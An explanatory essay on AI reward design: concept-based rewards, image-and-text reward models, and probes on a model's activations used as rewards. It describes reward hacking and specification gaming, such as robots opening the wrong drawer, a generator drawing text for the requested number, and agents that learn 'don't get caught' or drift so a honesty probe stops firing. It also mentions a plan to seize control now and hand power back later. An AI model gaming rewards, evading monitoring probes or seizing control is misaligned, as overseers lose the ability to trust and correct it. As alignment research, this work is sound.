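A commenter replied that people do this all the time. Judging a plan by one's present concept protects that concept, however shallow it is. Someone who knows the moon only as a white circle overhead will accept a paper circle. Telling her that the real moon is a distant rock may not help, because by her present standards she would be trading something easy to protect for something very hard to protect. The commenter's example was people who say they value peace and harmony but mostly avoid conflict, and who resist hearing the difference. Byrnes agreed that an agent could end up valuing the wrong concept, but he considers this a separate failure from self-deception. That seems right, but as with the thermostat's reward function, an agent that judges changes by its present standards will also resist repairs to a bad concept.

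### Which concept to choose

Byrnes picked "human flourishing" as an example because it matches recognisable situations and the agent probably stores it as a single unit. He had doubts about more sophisticated targets, such as "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. When Byrnes asked himself what that phrase resembled, he thought of philosophical blog posts. An agent that matched plans to such a concept might not be matching them to anything in the world.

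Designers could also use two concepts together. In an older proposal that *Reward Function Design* reprints, an agent scores each plan on how well it matches "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control". The exact wording matters, because if the second concept were "the humans will ultimately wind up in control", a plan to take over now and hand back power later could still score well.

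How the scores are combined also matters. If they are added, a plan that scores 100 for paperclips and 0 for human control beats one that scores 40 for each. Byrnes suggests diminishing returns or minimum scores, so that no amount of success on one concept makes up for a disaster on another.

He called the whole plan mediocre. He had no strong reason to believe it would or wouldn't work, and he hoped only for a future much better than the present. It was the plan he would suggest if somebody published a dangerous algorithm tomorrow and the world needed an answer quickly. By the time of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he had become more pessimistic.

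### Labels that fit two concepts

Designers might try to find the concept by showing the agent videos and noting which activations appear when a character says "human flourishing". Those activations could equally represent flourishing, a person saying the words, or a person saying the words in a video.

Collecting more of the same labels doesn't help. Let A be "people are flourishing" and B be "someone says 'flourishing'". Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after seeing the labels:

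$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{labels})}{P(B \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{labels} \mid A)}{P(\text{labels} \mid B)}$$

If both A and B are true in every clip, they predict the labels equally well. The last fraction is then 1, and a thousand clips leave the odds exactly where they started. Now add a clip of a family enjoying a meal without using the word. If people label such clips correctly 90% of the time, a "flourishing" label multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9, and three such labels multiply them by 729. (This treats the labellers' mistakes as independent.)

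Designers have to think of each alternative concept before they can collect examples that rule it out. Every clip is a video, for instance, so no number of clips can separate "people are flourishing" from "people are flourishing on screen". An agent with the second concept might pursue it by producing films. Byrnes proposes studying the candidate activations directly, including when they occur and what they connect to, before giving them any value. He also thinks it is particularly important for the agent to learn that the real world is real and videos aren't, which might require some training in a robot body.

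### Concepts about the agent itself

Some of the most useful concepts describe the agent's own conduct, such as "I am being helpful" or "I am being honest". These are harder to label than flourishing, which many films depict.

Designers can label a video of Alice deceiving Bob as "deception", but this teaches the concept in the third person. An agent that dislikes being deceptive itself is reassuring, but one that dislikes it when people are deceptive is alarming, because it might decide to act against people who lie.

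The direct way to find the first-person concept is to record the agent's activations while it is sincerely helping. But to an observer, sincere help looks the same as help from an agent that is waiting for a chance to behave differently. Suppose the designers of the research summariser record its activations whenever the doctor confirms that a summary is accurate. The recordings might capture "I am reporting this honestly", or they might capture "she can check this one", which would be true of every summary in the sample.

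Better interpretability tools could show how the agent represents itself, so that designers could combine "I" with a concept of deception learned from videos. Byrnes doesn't know whether this is possible, but he notes that people seem to do something similar. A teenager who sees that all her friends wear green lipstick, for example, may start to want some herself. Designers could instead let the agent act and label what it does, but that is risky if the actions are dangerous, and the labels would again cover only the dishonesty that somebody catches.

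Byrnes thinks concepts about itself make an agent more cautious than caring about good outcomes alone would. An agent that minds causing harm much more than it minds harm in general will tend to do nothing when unsure, whereas one that cares only about the final outcome has no particular reason to hold back.

### When useful things acquire value of their own

Setting every other value to zero would probably make the agent incompetent. It could in principle work out from scratch each time that charging its battery helps people to flourish, but no agent has time for that. It needs to attach value directly to steps that have proved useful. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this by passing some of the value of a result back to whatever led to it.

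Over time the agent would come to value flourishing and also useful things such as money, computers and to-do lists. Nothing in the underlying code marks flourishing as the end and the others as means. If the agent later reflects on what it cares about, it might choose computers over flourishing.

Byrnes hopes that the means will always have less value than the end, since they get their value from it. That may be true, but a plan devoted to the means can still score higher than one that only partly serves the end. Suppose flourishing is worth 10 and computers 8. A plan that is entirely about acquiring computers scores 8, while a plan that is half about flourishing, with the rest worth nothing, scores 5. The failure resembles one Marklund and colleagues found in learned rewards, where a little value mixed into the reward can keep an agent at an intermediate step forever.

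*Perils* describes a possible patch that alters the learning algorithm so that the value of flourishing can't fade and no other value can come close to it. With a cap of 2 on every other value, the computer plan would lose. A low cap might slow the agent's learning, although Byrnes expects an agent that plans well to need these shortcuts less.

### When the concept comes apart

The harder problem arises in situations unlike any the agent has seen. A concept like flourishing combines things that usually go together, such as health, friendship and freedom. Two versions of the concept that match in every familiar case can still differ widely in unfamiliar ones.

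Suppose one agent's concept takes the average of health, friendship and freedom, and another's takes the lowest of the three. Both concepts give 6 to a familiar life that scores 6 on each quality. A comfortable prison might score 10 on health and friendship but 0 on freedom. The first agent would give it 6.7 and prefer it to the familiar life, while the second would give it 0. Training on familiar lives, where the three qualities rise and fall together, would not have revealed this difference.

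Byrnes has suggested several ways that rewarding an agent for matching the concept of "human flourishing" could go wrong. The agent might stop human society from changing, because any change would make the match worse. It might replace people with an endless version of the computer game The Sims, if that matched the concept better than real people could. Or it might develop new concepts to describe the world, all of which would start with no value, and stop valuing people altogether. Byrnes offers these as examples of how little anyone can predict, and he also thinks a good future is possible.

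*Perils* adds that people may underestimate the problem because "flourishing" is nearly a synonym for "good". When a person asks whether some strange future counts as flourishing, she imagines it from various angles and notices how she feels about it, so her answer draws on her whole moral sense. The word seems to extend smoothly to new cases because she judges each one this way. An agent that has the concept but not her feelings would have only the bundle of associations to judge by.

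Language models appear to be a counterexample, since they give sensible answers about bizarre science-fiction scenarios. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so those scenarios aren't really new to the models. A reader commenting on *Perils* disagreed, arguing that much of morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning, which a model can learn from text. The reader added that human instincts are a poor standard, since hardly anyone objected to slavery before the eighteenth century, and would rather have the world run by something with the morals of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, than by a randomly chosen human.

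Byrnes conceded that he might have been thinking about this wrongly. He considers today's language models basically fine, mainly because they learned by imitating people. He worries about what happens as reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of training, and about future systems that don't learn by imitation at all.

Designers could also try to notice when a concept is breaking down. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic about detecting it. Warning signs would include detectors that normally agree starting to disagree, or a plan that looks good and bad by turns as the agent attends to different parts of it. He is less sure what should happen next:

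- **The agent could reject any plan that triggers the alarm.** If this happens too often it will get nothing done, and its developers will be tempted to turn the alarm down until it does.
- **The system could stop and ask a person.** But the "question" might consist of billions of activations that nobody can read.
- **The agent could want to ask for clarification.** Then "asking for clarification" is another concept that can come apart, for instance when the supervisor is drunk or the agent can choose how to phrase the question.

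### The updating dilemma

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* explains why using new labels to keep correcting a concept that drifts or breaks may not work either. Byrnes calls this problem the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". A visceral reaction is the agent's immediate sense that something is, for example, good or honest.

If designers keep updating the concept, the agent learns whatever the labels reward, including labeling mistakes. Eventually, new technology or ideas create situations where the labels don't match what the designers intended. If designers stop updating the concept, it stays fixed while the agent's understanding changes, until the concept no longer means what it used to.

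The research summariser could run into both problems. Suppose its concept of "accurate" comes from the doctor's labels, and she tends to mark confident summaries as accurate. With continued updates, the concept moves towards confidence. Suppose the designers freeze the concept after the first year to prevent this. Medicine then adopts a new kind of trial with different statistics, and the summariser learns to represent evidence differently. The frozen concept still scores every summary, but it responds to features of the old kind of report.

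*Perils* calls the two sides "over-sculpting" and "under-sculpting" an agent's desires. Over-sculpting makes the desires fit the reward so closely that the agent exploits the reward's faults, which is specification gaming. Under-sculpting leaves the desires only partly matched to the reward, which can produce goal misgeneralisation. Editing in a value for flourishing and then blocking further changes is an extreme case of under-sculpting.

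In ordinary machine learning, stopping training early often works because a network tends to learn simple, general patterns before it learns the noise in its data. Wentworth suggested in 2020 that something similar might apply to human values. Byrnes doubts that the intended concept is always the simpler one. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes, and he expects the agent to learn the second one first because getting caught has immediate consequences. If so, stopping early would preserve the wrong concept.

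A more selective approach would update the concept only when the labels are trustworthy. Byrnes hypothesized that human compassion works a bit like this. The brain would refine its sense of other people's feelings while they are physically present and leave it unchanged while they are absent, so most people don't gradually learn that it's acceptable to mistreat distant friends. He later decided that he had read too much into this. According to *Notes*, pausing updates produces things like phobias and risk aversion, not kindness. It matters more that the reward responds to the right thing, in this case the belief that someone else is happy or suffering.

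He now leans towards continued updating if forced to choose, mainly because people already live that way. He would also have the first powerful AI give advice instead of deploying new technology itself, which would delay some unfamiliar situations. The delay is shorter than one might hope, because an agent can overturn its own concepts just by thinking hard about philosophy.

### The case for shared concepts

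John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is more hopeful that a label can pick out the right thing. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many concepts reflect the structure of the world, so different minds will tend to arrive at the same ones. The sign of a natural concept is that many separate parts of the world carry the same information. His example is daytime. Anyone who measures bright light outside her house can be confident that it is also bright outside her office. "Daytime" summarises what these measurements have in common, and the concept would probably also be useful to a machine that had to predict them.

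If "human values" or "helpfulness" is a concept like that, designers may not need to build it. In 2022 Wentworth proposed "retargeting the search". He expects a capable network to develop a general process that takes a goal as an input and finds ways to reach it. Designers would use interpretability tools to find that process and the concept they want, then make that concept the process's goal. Byrnes's plan is similar, but he expects beliefs and desires to be separate parts of the system from the start, whereas Wentworth expects training to produce one large structure that contains both.

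Byrnes and Wentworth disagree more about the future than the present. To decide whether a new technology is good, an agent has to judge a world in which people already use it, and Byrnes argues that such a world may have different natural concepts. Wentworth expects new concepts to be of a familiar kind. Someone who grew up in a desert, for example, may have no concept of snow but can easily learn it. If so, an AI could predict how people would value the new technology without having human drives itself. Byrnes replies that people use their whole minds to work out how they feel about something new, so a good enough prediction might amount to running a human-like AI inside the original AI.

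Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, questioned whether a concept has to be nearly perfect. The smiley-face argument depends on the assumption that the agent searches for whatever gets the highest score. In a 2022 essay, Turner compared a child who cares about doing what his mother would judge to be hard work with a child who cares about working hard. The first child gets what he wants if he tricks his mother, but the second does not. The second child's idea of hard work may be rough, but he isn't looking for flaws in it to exploit.

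The more plans an agent considers, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a flaw in its concept. Suppose one plan in a million exploits such a flaw and outscores every plan that doesn't. An agent that considers 1,000 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, and an agent that considers 10 million is almost certain to. But Turner's argument doesn't depend on keeping the search small, because an agent that cares about flourishing, and knows that its judgement can be fooled, has a reason to avoid plans that would fool it.

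A commenter on *Perils* gave a counterexample. Someone's quickest route to work goes through a passage that smells terrible. She doesn't object to a plan to wear a mask, because it blocks the smell she dislikes. A capable agent might likewise plan around its own reaction against dishonesty. Turner's argument holds only if the agent's values apply to its plans as a whole, including plans to stop those values from operating. Byrnes's edited agent might meet this condition, since it judges every thought by how strongly it activates the concept, but this is uncomfortably close to what the first child does.

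### Evidence from inside language models

Experiments could test some of this. Wentworth's view would gain support if networks with different designs and training data learned the same version of a concept like "honest", and if those versions still matched one another and people's judgments on cases unlike anything in training. It would lose support if the networks agreed only on familiar cases. The best test of Turner's view would be to give agents an imperfect concept as a motive, improve their planning, and see whether they start to exploit the imperfections.

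Interpretability research has found considerable overlap in how concepts are represented, both across languages within a model and across models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that the model used much of the same internal machinery for smallness and for opposites in all three languages. The same year Rishi Jha and colleagues converted one model's numerical codes for texts into another's without any matched examples. That would be very hard if each model organised meaning in its own way.

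Tools for finding concepts are less consistent. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, also in 2025, trained a concept-finding network more than once on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In one large network, only about 30% of the features matched between runs. Two teams could therefore look for "flourishing" in the same model and find different sets of activations, even if the model has a good concept of it.

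Shared concepts may also come from the training data as much as from the world. Language models learn from human writing, so they would pick up human concepts whether or not those concepts were natural in Wentworth's sense. This still helps designers, and *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that learning such concepts early makes them more likely to shape an AI's motivations. It is less reassuring about agents that learn mostly from their own experience. "Small" is also an easy case, because people rarely disagree about it and no agent in these studies was trying to make things look smaller than they were.

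## Image-and-text models as concept rewards

The simplest concept-based reward now in use is a network's score for how well a camera image matches a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward is behaviour-based, and the network is separate from the agent and frozen, so training the agent doesn't change it.

### Scoring a picture against a phrase

A common choice of network is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One half of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other half turns text into a list of the same length. Training on captioned images pulls the lists for matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the phrase, t, and that of the image, s:

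$$R = \frac{\mathbf{t} \cdot \mathbf{s}}{\|\mathbf{t}\| \, \|\mathbf{s}\|}$$

This is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three, which represent "robot", "kneeling" and "cluttered background". The phrase has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). A picture of a standing robot in an empty room, (1, 0, 0), scores 0.8. A picture of a kneeling robot in a cluttered room, (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), scores only 0.77 because the clutter lowers its score.

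Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a correction for this. The designer adds a baseline phrase that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". If g, b and s are the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the image, all scaled to length 1, and L is the line through g and b, the corrected reward is

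$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| \alpha \,\mathrm{proj}_L \mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \big\|^2$$

Here proj_L s is the point on the line closest to s, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary cosine similarity, and at α = 1 it keeps only the image's position along the line from baseline to goal. In the example, with a baseline of (1, 0, 0), the standing robot scores 0.8 at any α, while the kneeling robot rises to 0.94 at α = 0.5 and 0.999 at α = 1. The line may also leave out something that matters, so Rocamonde and colleagues tune α. Most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

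### Teaching a simulated robot to kneel

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses. They described each pose in one sentence and used the uncorrected reward. One of them watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time.

| Pose | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
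| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |

The researchers attribute most of the failures to known limits of CLIP, such as weak spatial reasoning. They suspect that CLIP can't distinguish poses as similar as standing with crossed arms and simply standing. The robot may also be unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round.

The robot also learned better when the simulation looked more realistic, presumably because CLIP does best on pictures that resemble the ones it was trained on. The robot learned to kneel in 36% of attempts with the simulator's standard graphics, 91% with more realistic colours and textures, and 100% with a better camera angle as well.

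The size of the CLIP model made an even bigger difference. The robot always learned to kneel with the largest model but never with the three smaller ones. Yet the scores' agreement with human labels improved smoothly with model size, so testing the scorer alone would not have shown at which size training would start to work.

Rocamonde and colleagues call the method "remarkably robust" when the model is large enough. A person judged the poses, so the robot had not just found positions that fooled CLIP. But the robot could change only its own pose in front of a fixed camera, which left it few ways to create a misleading picture. The researchers left tests of stronger optimisation to future work and advised independent monitoring of agents trained this way.

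### Why false positives do more harm

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, explain why false positives (rewards for failures) are usually worse than false negatives (successes that earn no reward). An agent that gets a reward by mistake will try to reach the same state again, while missed rewards only slow its learning, because it can still learn from other successes.

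Suppose a detector misses nine successes in ten at random. A success still earns 0.1 on average and a failure earns 0, so succeeding remains the best policy. If the detector also always gives 0.2 to one kind of failure, failing in that way becomes the best policy.

Lin and colleagues tested this on a robot arm reaching for a target, flipping some of the rewards at random. The arm learned the task even with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased. Part of the reason is that false rewards can outnumber real ones when successes are rare. If 1% of the states an agent visits are successes, a false-positive rate of 10% produces about ten false rewards for each real one. A false-negative rate of 90% removes most of the real rewards but adds no false ones.

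Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, measured the effect in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to get through three rooms and leave by a door, with extra rewards for following written instructions. A program that read the game's internal state gave these extra rewards, so the researchers could control its errors. All four agents below also received a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The last column shows the total reward over training, which is higher when an agent learns faster.

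| Extra reward | Reached the exit | Reward over training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small rewards for coming near a target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Rewards for steps in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

Agents with the third reward fell off cliffs more often, because a fall could take them close enough to a target to receive some reward. Agents with the fourth reward kept trying to carry out the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key.

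Huang and colleagues treat the first row as a detector that misses every success, and conclude that false positives are worse than false negatives. That comparison depends on the curiosity bonus, which gives agents something else to learn from when the detector misses a success. Without the bonus, agents with no extra reward never reached the exit, while agents with the correct extra reward always did.

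Systematic misses can also matter more than random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a checker that rejected every answer in English. This only delayed learning, because one language model switched to Chinese and another found a way to fool the language detector. But if a checker rejects every answer in a subject, the model gets no signal for learning that subject.

Cosine similarity is prone to false positives. Even after Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on their games, it gave high scores to videos played backwards, to instructions with "do not" added and to steps in the wrong order. In Crafter, only about 2% of the scorer's rewards were false on test data, yet agents trained with it did worse than agents trained without it. The fixed instructions also suited that game badly, so false rewards may not fully explain this.

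Their remedy gives a reward only once per instruction, when the detector's score passes a high threshold, and reduces the reward if the detector has been firing often. In a maze task this raised an agent's score from 12.4 to 37.5, compared with 24.9 for an agent with no image-and-text reward. In Crafter it lowered the score from 9.4 to 8.0, because the remedy reduces frequent rewards and the agent has to repeat some actions, such as drinking.

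### From matching to grading

Newer systems use vision-language models that can answer questions about images and videos. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 of these and related methods. One of them, RL-VLM-F, asks a model to compare two images and trains a reward model on the answers, much as RLHF does with human comparisons. Another, GVL, shuffles a video's frames before asking how complete the task is in each, so that the model can't just give later frames higher estimates.

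Asking an image-and-text model directly whether a task has succeeded tends to produce false positives. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) notes that models often report success too early, and tunes the wording of the question on a few demonstrations before training begins. *VLAW* (2026) counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives.

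Another approach is to fine-tune the scorer on failures as well as successes. Most robot recordings show successes, so in *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failed examples from them by changing a video's instruction or cutting the video short. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt at "clean the pot on the stove". They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to grade attempts from 1 to 5.

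On examples that people had checked, its average error was 0.67 grades, compared with 0.89 for the same model before fine-tuning and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The improvement was smaller on recordings of robots' natural successes and failures, from 0.85 to 0.77. Lee and colleagues also used the graders to train a real robot arm, with 20 test trials per result:

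| Source of reward | Moved a toy onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In one case, the Gemini model scored an attempt 5 out of 5 even though the drawer stayed shut. When the researchers prompted it to describe the video, its description included a grasp and a pull that had not happened.

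In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on more than a million recordings, including many failures. It learned both to estimate progress and to pick the better of two attempts. Adding the comparisons and the failures raised its agreement with the true ranking of attempts in unfamiliar scenes from 0.31 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Training against Robometer raised a real robot's success rate from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, while training against the smaller RoboReward model reached 55%. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object.

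### The wrong drawer

Robometer had a similar weakness. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) used it to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed wrong-drawer failures. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the true completion signal.

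Neither of the usual checks would have caught this. Success was rising, and Robometer seemed accurate. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but it outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer failures were about 17% of all failures, so the easy cases dominated the overall figure:

$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

The explanation Shapira and colleagues gave for sycophancy also applies here. Weak optimisation favours outcomes that score above the average of competing outcomes. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore both became more common, while attempts that achieved little became less common.

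Designers can compare these averages before training. Luo and colleagues did so for a task in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. They predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two they disappeared. The comparison matched the outcome in all nine of their studies, and in seven they had made the prediction in advance.

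They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not mentioned in the instruction to its starting position, redraws the scene and scores the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no extra reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, this eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

Liang, Lin and colleagues found other gaps when they tested 27 scorers on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores were good enough for choosing between whole attempts, but scores given during an attempt reflected how far along it was more than whether the task's conditions were met. No scorer indicated that the camera had missed the view needed to judge the attempt. A robot hand that blocks the camera, like the one Christiano and colleagues' method produced, could therefore still receive an undeserved high score.

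### Images made to fool a classifier

These robots' exploits look like ordinary mistakes. Much stranger ones are possible when someone controls every pixel. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced images that looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but that image classifiers labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. One of their methods repeatedly changed the pixels x in whatever direction raised the classifier's score f:

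$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x f(x)$$

where η is the size of each change. Another method made random changes and kept the images that scored higher. It needed only the scores, which are also all that a reinforcement learning agent gets.

A robot can change the image its reward model receives only by arranging a physical scene, which rules out most adversarial images. But some effective tricks are easy to stage. OpenAI researchers showed in 2021 that CLIP would classify an apple as an iPod if it had a handwritten "iPod" label stuck on it. For a robot that can write, holding up the word "kneeling" might be an easier way to earn reward than kneeling.

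Agents that make images have more freedom, and at least one has learned a trick of this kind. In 2023 Kevin Black and colleagues trained an image generator to draw a requested number of animals, using a vision-language model to supply the reward. The generator instead learned to draw text that loosely resembled the number. This is close to what Yudkowsky feared from Hibbard's smile detector, although the pictures were harmless. The wrong-drawer error may be a more practical worry for now, because it is harder to notice.

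### What freezing the detector does

If the agent can't access the scoring system, it can't change what a frozen detector responds to. The same picture gets the same score throughout training, which makes Luo's check possible because scores from before training still apply during it.

Freezing the detector also preserves its existing errors, and the agent can keep searching for them. Lin and colleagues warned in 2019 that an agent could exploit errors in a pretrained representation. Optimising more gently doesn't remove the problem. In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures kept increasing as the policy moved further from its starting point. Luo's check covers only failures that the untrained policy already makes and that someone has labelled. Training can produce new failures, and the agent still controls much of what the camera records.

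## Probes on the agent's own activations as rewards

A scorer that works from camera images or finished text can't reward anything that doesn't appear in them. A probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from a network's activations, might be able to reward such things, and some researchers now use probe scores as rewards.

### Turning a probe into a reward

Designers first train a probe on the agent's activations for outputs labelled, for example, "honest" or "dishonest". During reinforcement learning, they run the probe on the activations for each sampled output and add its score to the reward or subtract it.

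If the probe estimates the probability p that output y is dishonest, and r is the ordinary reward, the new reward is

$$R(y) = r(y) - \lambda\, p(y)$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the summariser writes three drafts about the same study. The doctor prefers drafts that overclaim, and the probe responds strongly to only one of them:

| Draft | Approval | Probe's score | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 4 |
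| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Overclaims | 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | −2.6 |
| Overclaims in other words | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

With the smaller penalty, the second draft earns less than the honest one, but the third draft earns the most. Once λ is above 3, the honest draft earns the most. This works only because the probe still scores the third draft slightly higher than the honest one. If both scored 0.1, no penalty would be large enough to put the honest draft ahead.

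A probe can detect things that an agent's behaviour doesn't show, and it takes little compute to run because it is tiny compared with the agent's network. Using a probe as a reward is risky, however, because designers also use probes to inspect a model after training. If training changes the agent so that the probe no longer responds to the agent's dishonesty, the reward becomes inaccurate and inspecting the model with that probe won't reveal the problem.

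### What the policy gradient leaves out

The agent's activations h depend on its parameters θ as well as on the text, so the average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y) - \lambda\, p(h_\theta(y))\big]$$

A change in θ can raise this average in two ways, and the full gradient has a term for each:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \lambda p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, p(h_\theta(y))\big]$$

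The first term makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The second changes the activations so that the probe responds less to the same outputs. The policy gradient uses only the first term. It weights each output by the probe's score, and no gradient passes through the probe.

At any point in training, the activations depend only on the text and the current weights, so two samples with the same text get the same score. Training can therefore compare different texts, but not different internal representations of the same text.

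Some pressure still comes through the text. If the summariser writes the three drafts equally often and λ is 0.5, the average reward is 0.7. The third draft, which overclaims in different words, scores 0.2 above that average, and the honest draft scores 0.05 below it, so training makes the third draft more common and the honest draft slightly rarer.

Activations can also change by accident, because every update alters the weights. The penalty doesn't steer these changes, but it favors some of the results. If the network's representation of one kind of overclaiming happens to drift away from what the probe responds to, that overclaiming is no longer penalized and may spread.

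Designers can rule out this accident by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model that reads the agent's output. The activations then no longer depend on θ, and the second term is zero. But the reward now depends only on the text, so it is a behaviour-based signal. If two agents write the same false sentence, one by mistake and one knowingly, they get the same score. The probe may still detect that the sentence is false, which makes it useful against factual errors, but it can't detect an intention that the agent acquired during training.

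### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy in this way to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact. They work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the result.

Their agent was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter Google model, which wrote long answers to factual questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the labels, using web search to check the claims. The researchers then trained four probes to predict these labels. One finds the words that make up a checkable claim, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. The third grades the agent's retractions of false claims, and the fourth grades its corrections.

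The agent received no reward for its original answer. When the second probe flagged a claim, the agent received a new prompt to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it, and to write any retraction or correction. One of the grading probes scored the result. The researchers multiplied that score by the original model's written marks for legibility and staying on topic, so that gibberish with a high probe score would receive little reward.

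After 360 training steps, hallucinations fell by 58%, but only when the trained model ran together with the probes. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, training by itself removed about 10. Inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it removed another 35, because the model then made fewer mistakes later in the answer. The other 13 of the 58 were claims that the agent fixed or retracted. For each flagged claim, the system also generated 32 candidate responses and used the probes to pick one.

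Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on the company's website, adds that much of the 35 came from the insertions. The untrained model, given the same kind of prompts, got a 24.9% reduction from them. The 58% is therefore the result of the whole system, and the reward is directly responsible for a fairly small part of it, although training also improved the corrections.

The researchers checked whether the model had lowered its count through shortcuts. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not become evasive. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks were mostly unchanged.

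The probes also still worked on the trained model. When the researchers picked corrections by running the grading probes on its activations instead of the original model's, the success rates were essentially the same, though they checked only one training run. With corrections inserted, 85% of the claims the detection probes flagged were false, and the probes flagged 56% of all false claims. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier for the agent than evading the probe, but acknowledge that further optimisation could change this. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

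The results also call for caution because Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final answers. A mistake it makes consistently would therefore count as a success, although the researchers did audit its verdicts by hand. The task also makes honesty easy, because an agent that can't correct a claim can always retract it for a good reward and gains nothing by defending it.

The experiment is stronger evidence for the appeal of probes. The researchers had the untrained Gemma write 256 candidate responses to each false claim. Choosing among them with the probe did nearly 15 percentage points better than choosing by Gemma's own ratings out of ten, so the model's activations carried information that its ratings did not. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost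 about $344,000.

A signal read from a model's activations can correlate with success and still be useless as a reward, because it may not cause success. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes an experiment with Octo-Base, a model that controls robots. The reward came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The features tracked the phase of the task and correlated with success in a small pilot. Choosing among candidate movements by this reward produced much higher reward scores than choosing at random, but the robot did not succeed more often.

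### Lie detectors for the people who label data

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, studied agents that had more reason to lie than Goodfire's. They built a set of 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, an honest answer and a deceptive one that contradicts the background. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

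One simulation assumed a developer with many cheap labellers, who tended to prefer a lie when they didn't recognise it, and a few expensive experts, who always recognised it. A probe trained on 5% of the examples monitored a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and any answer it flagged as a possible lie went to an expert. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so under the Bradley-Terry formula labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time.

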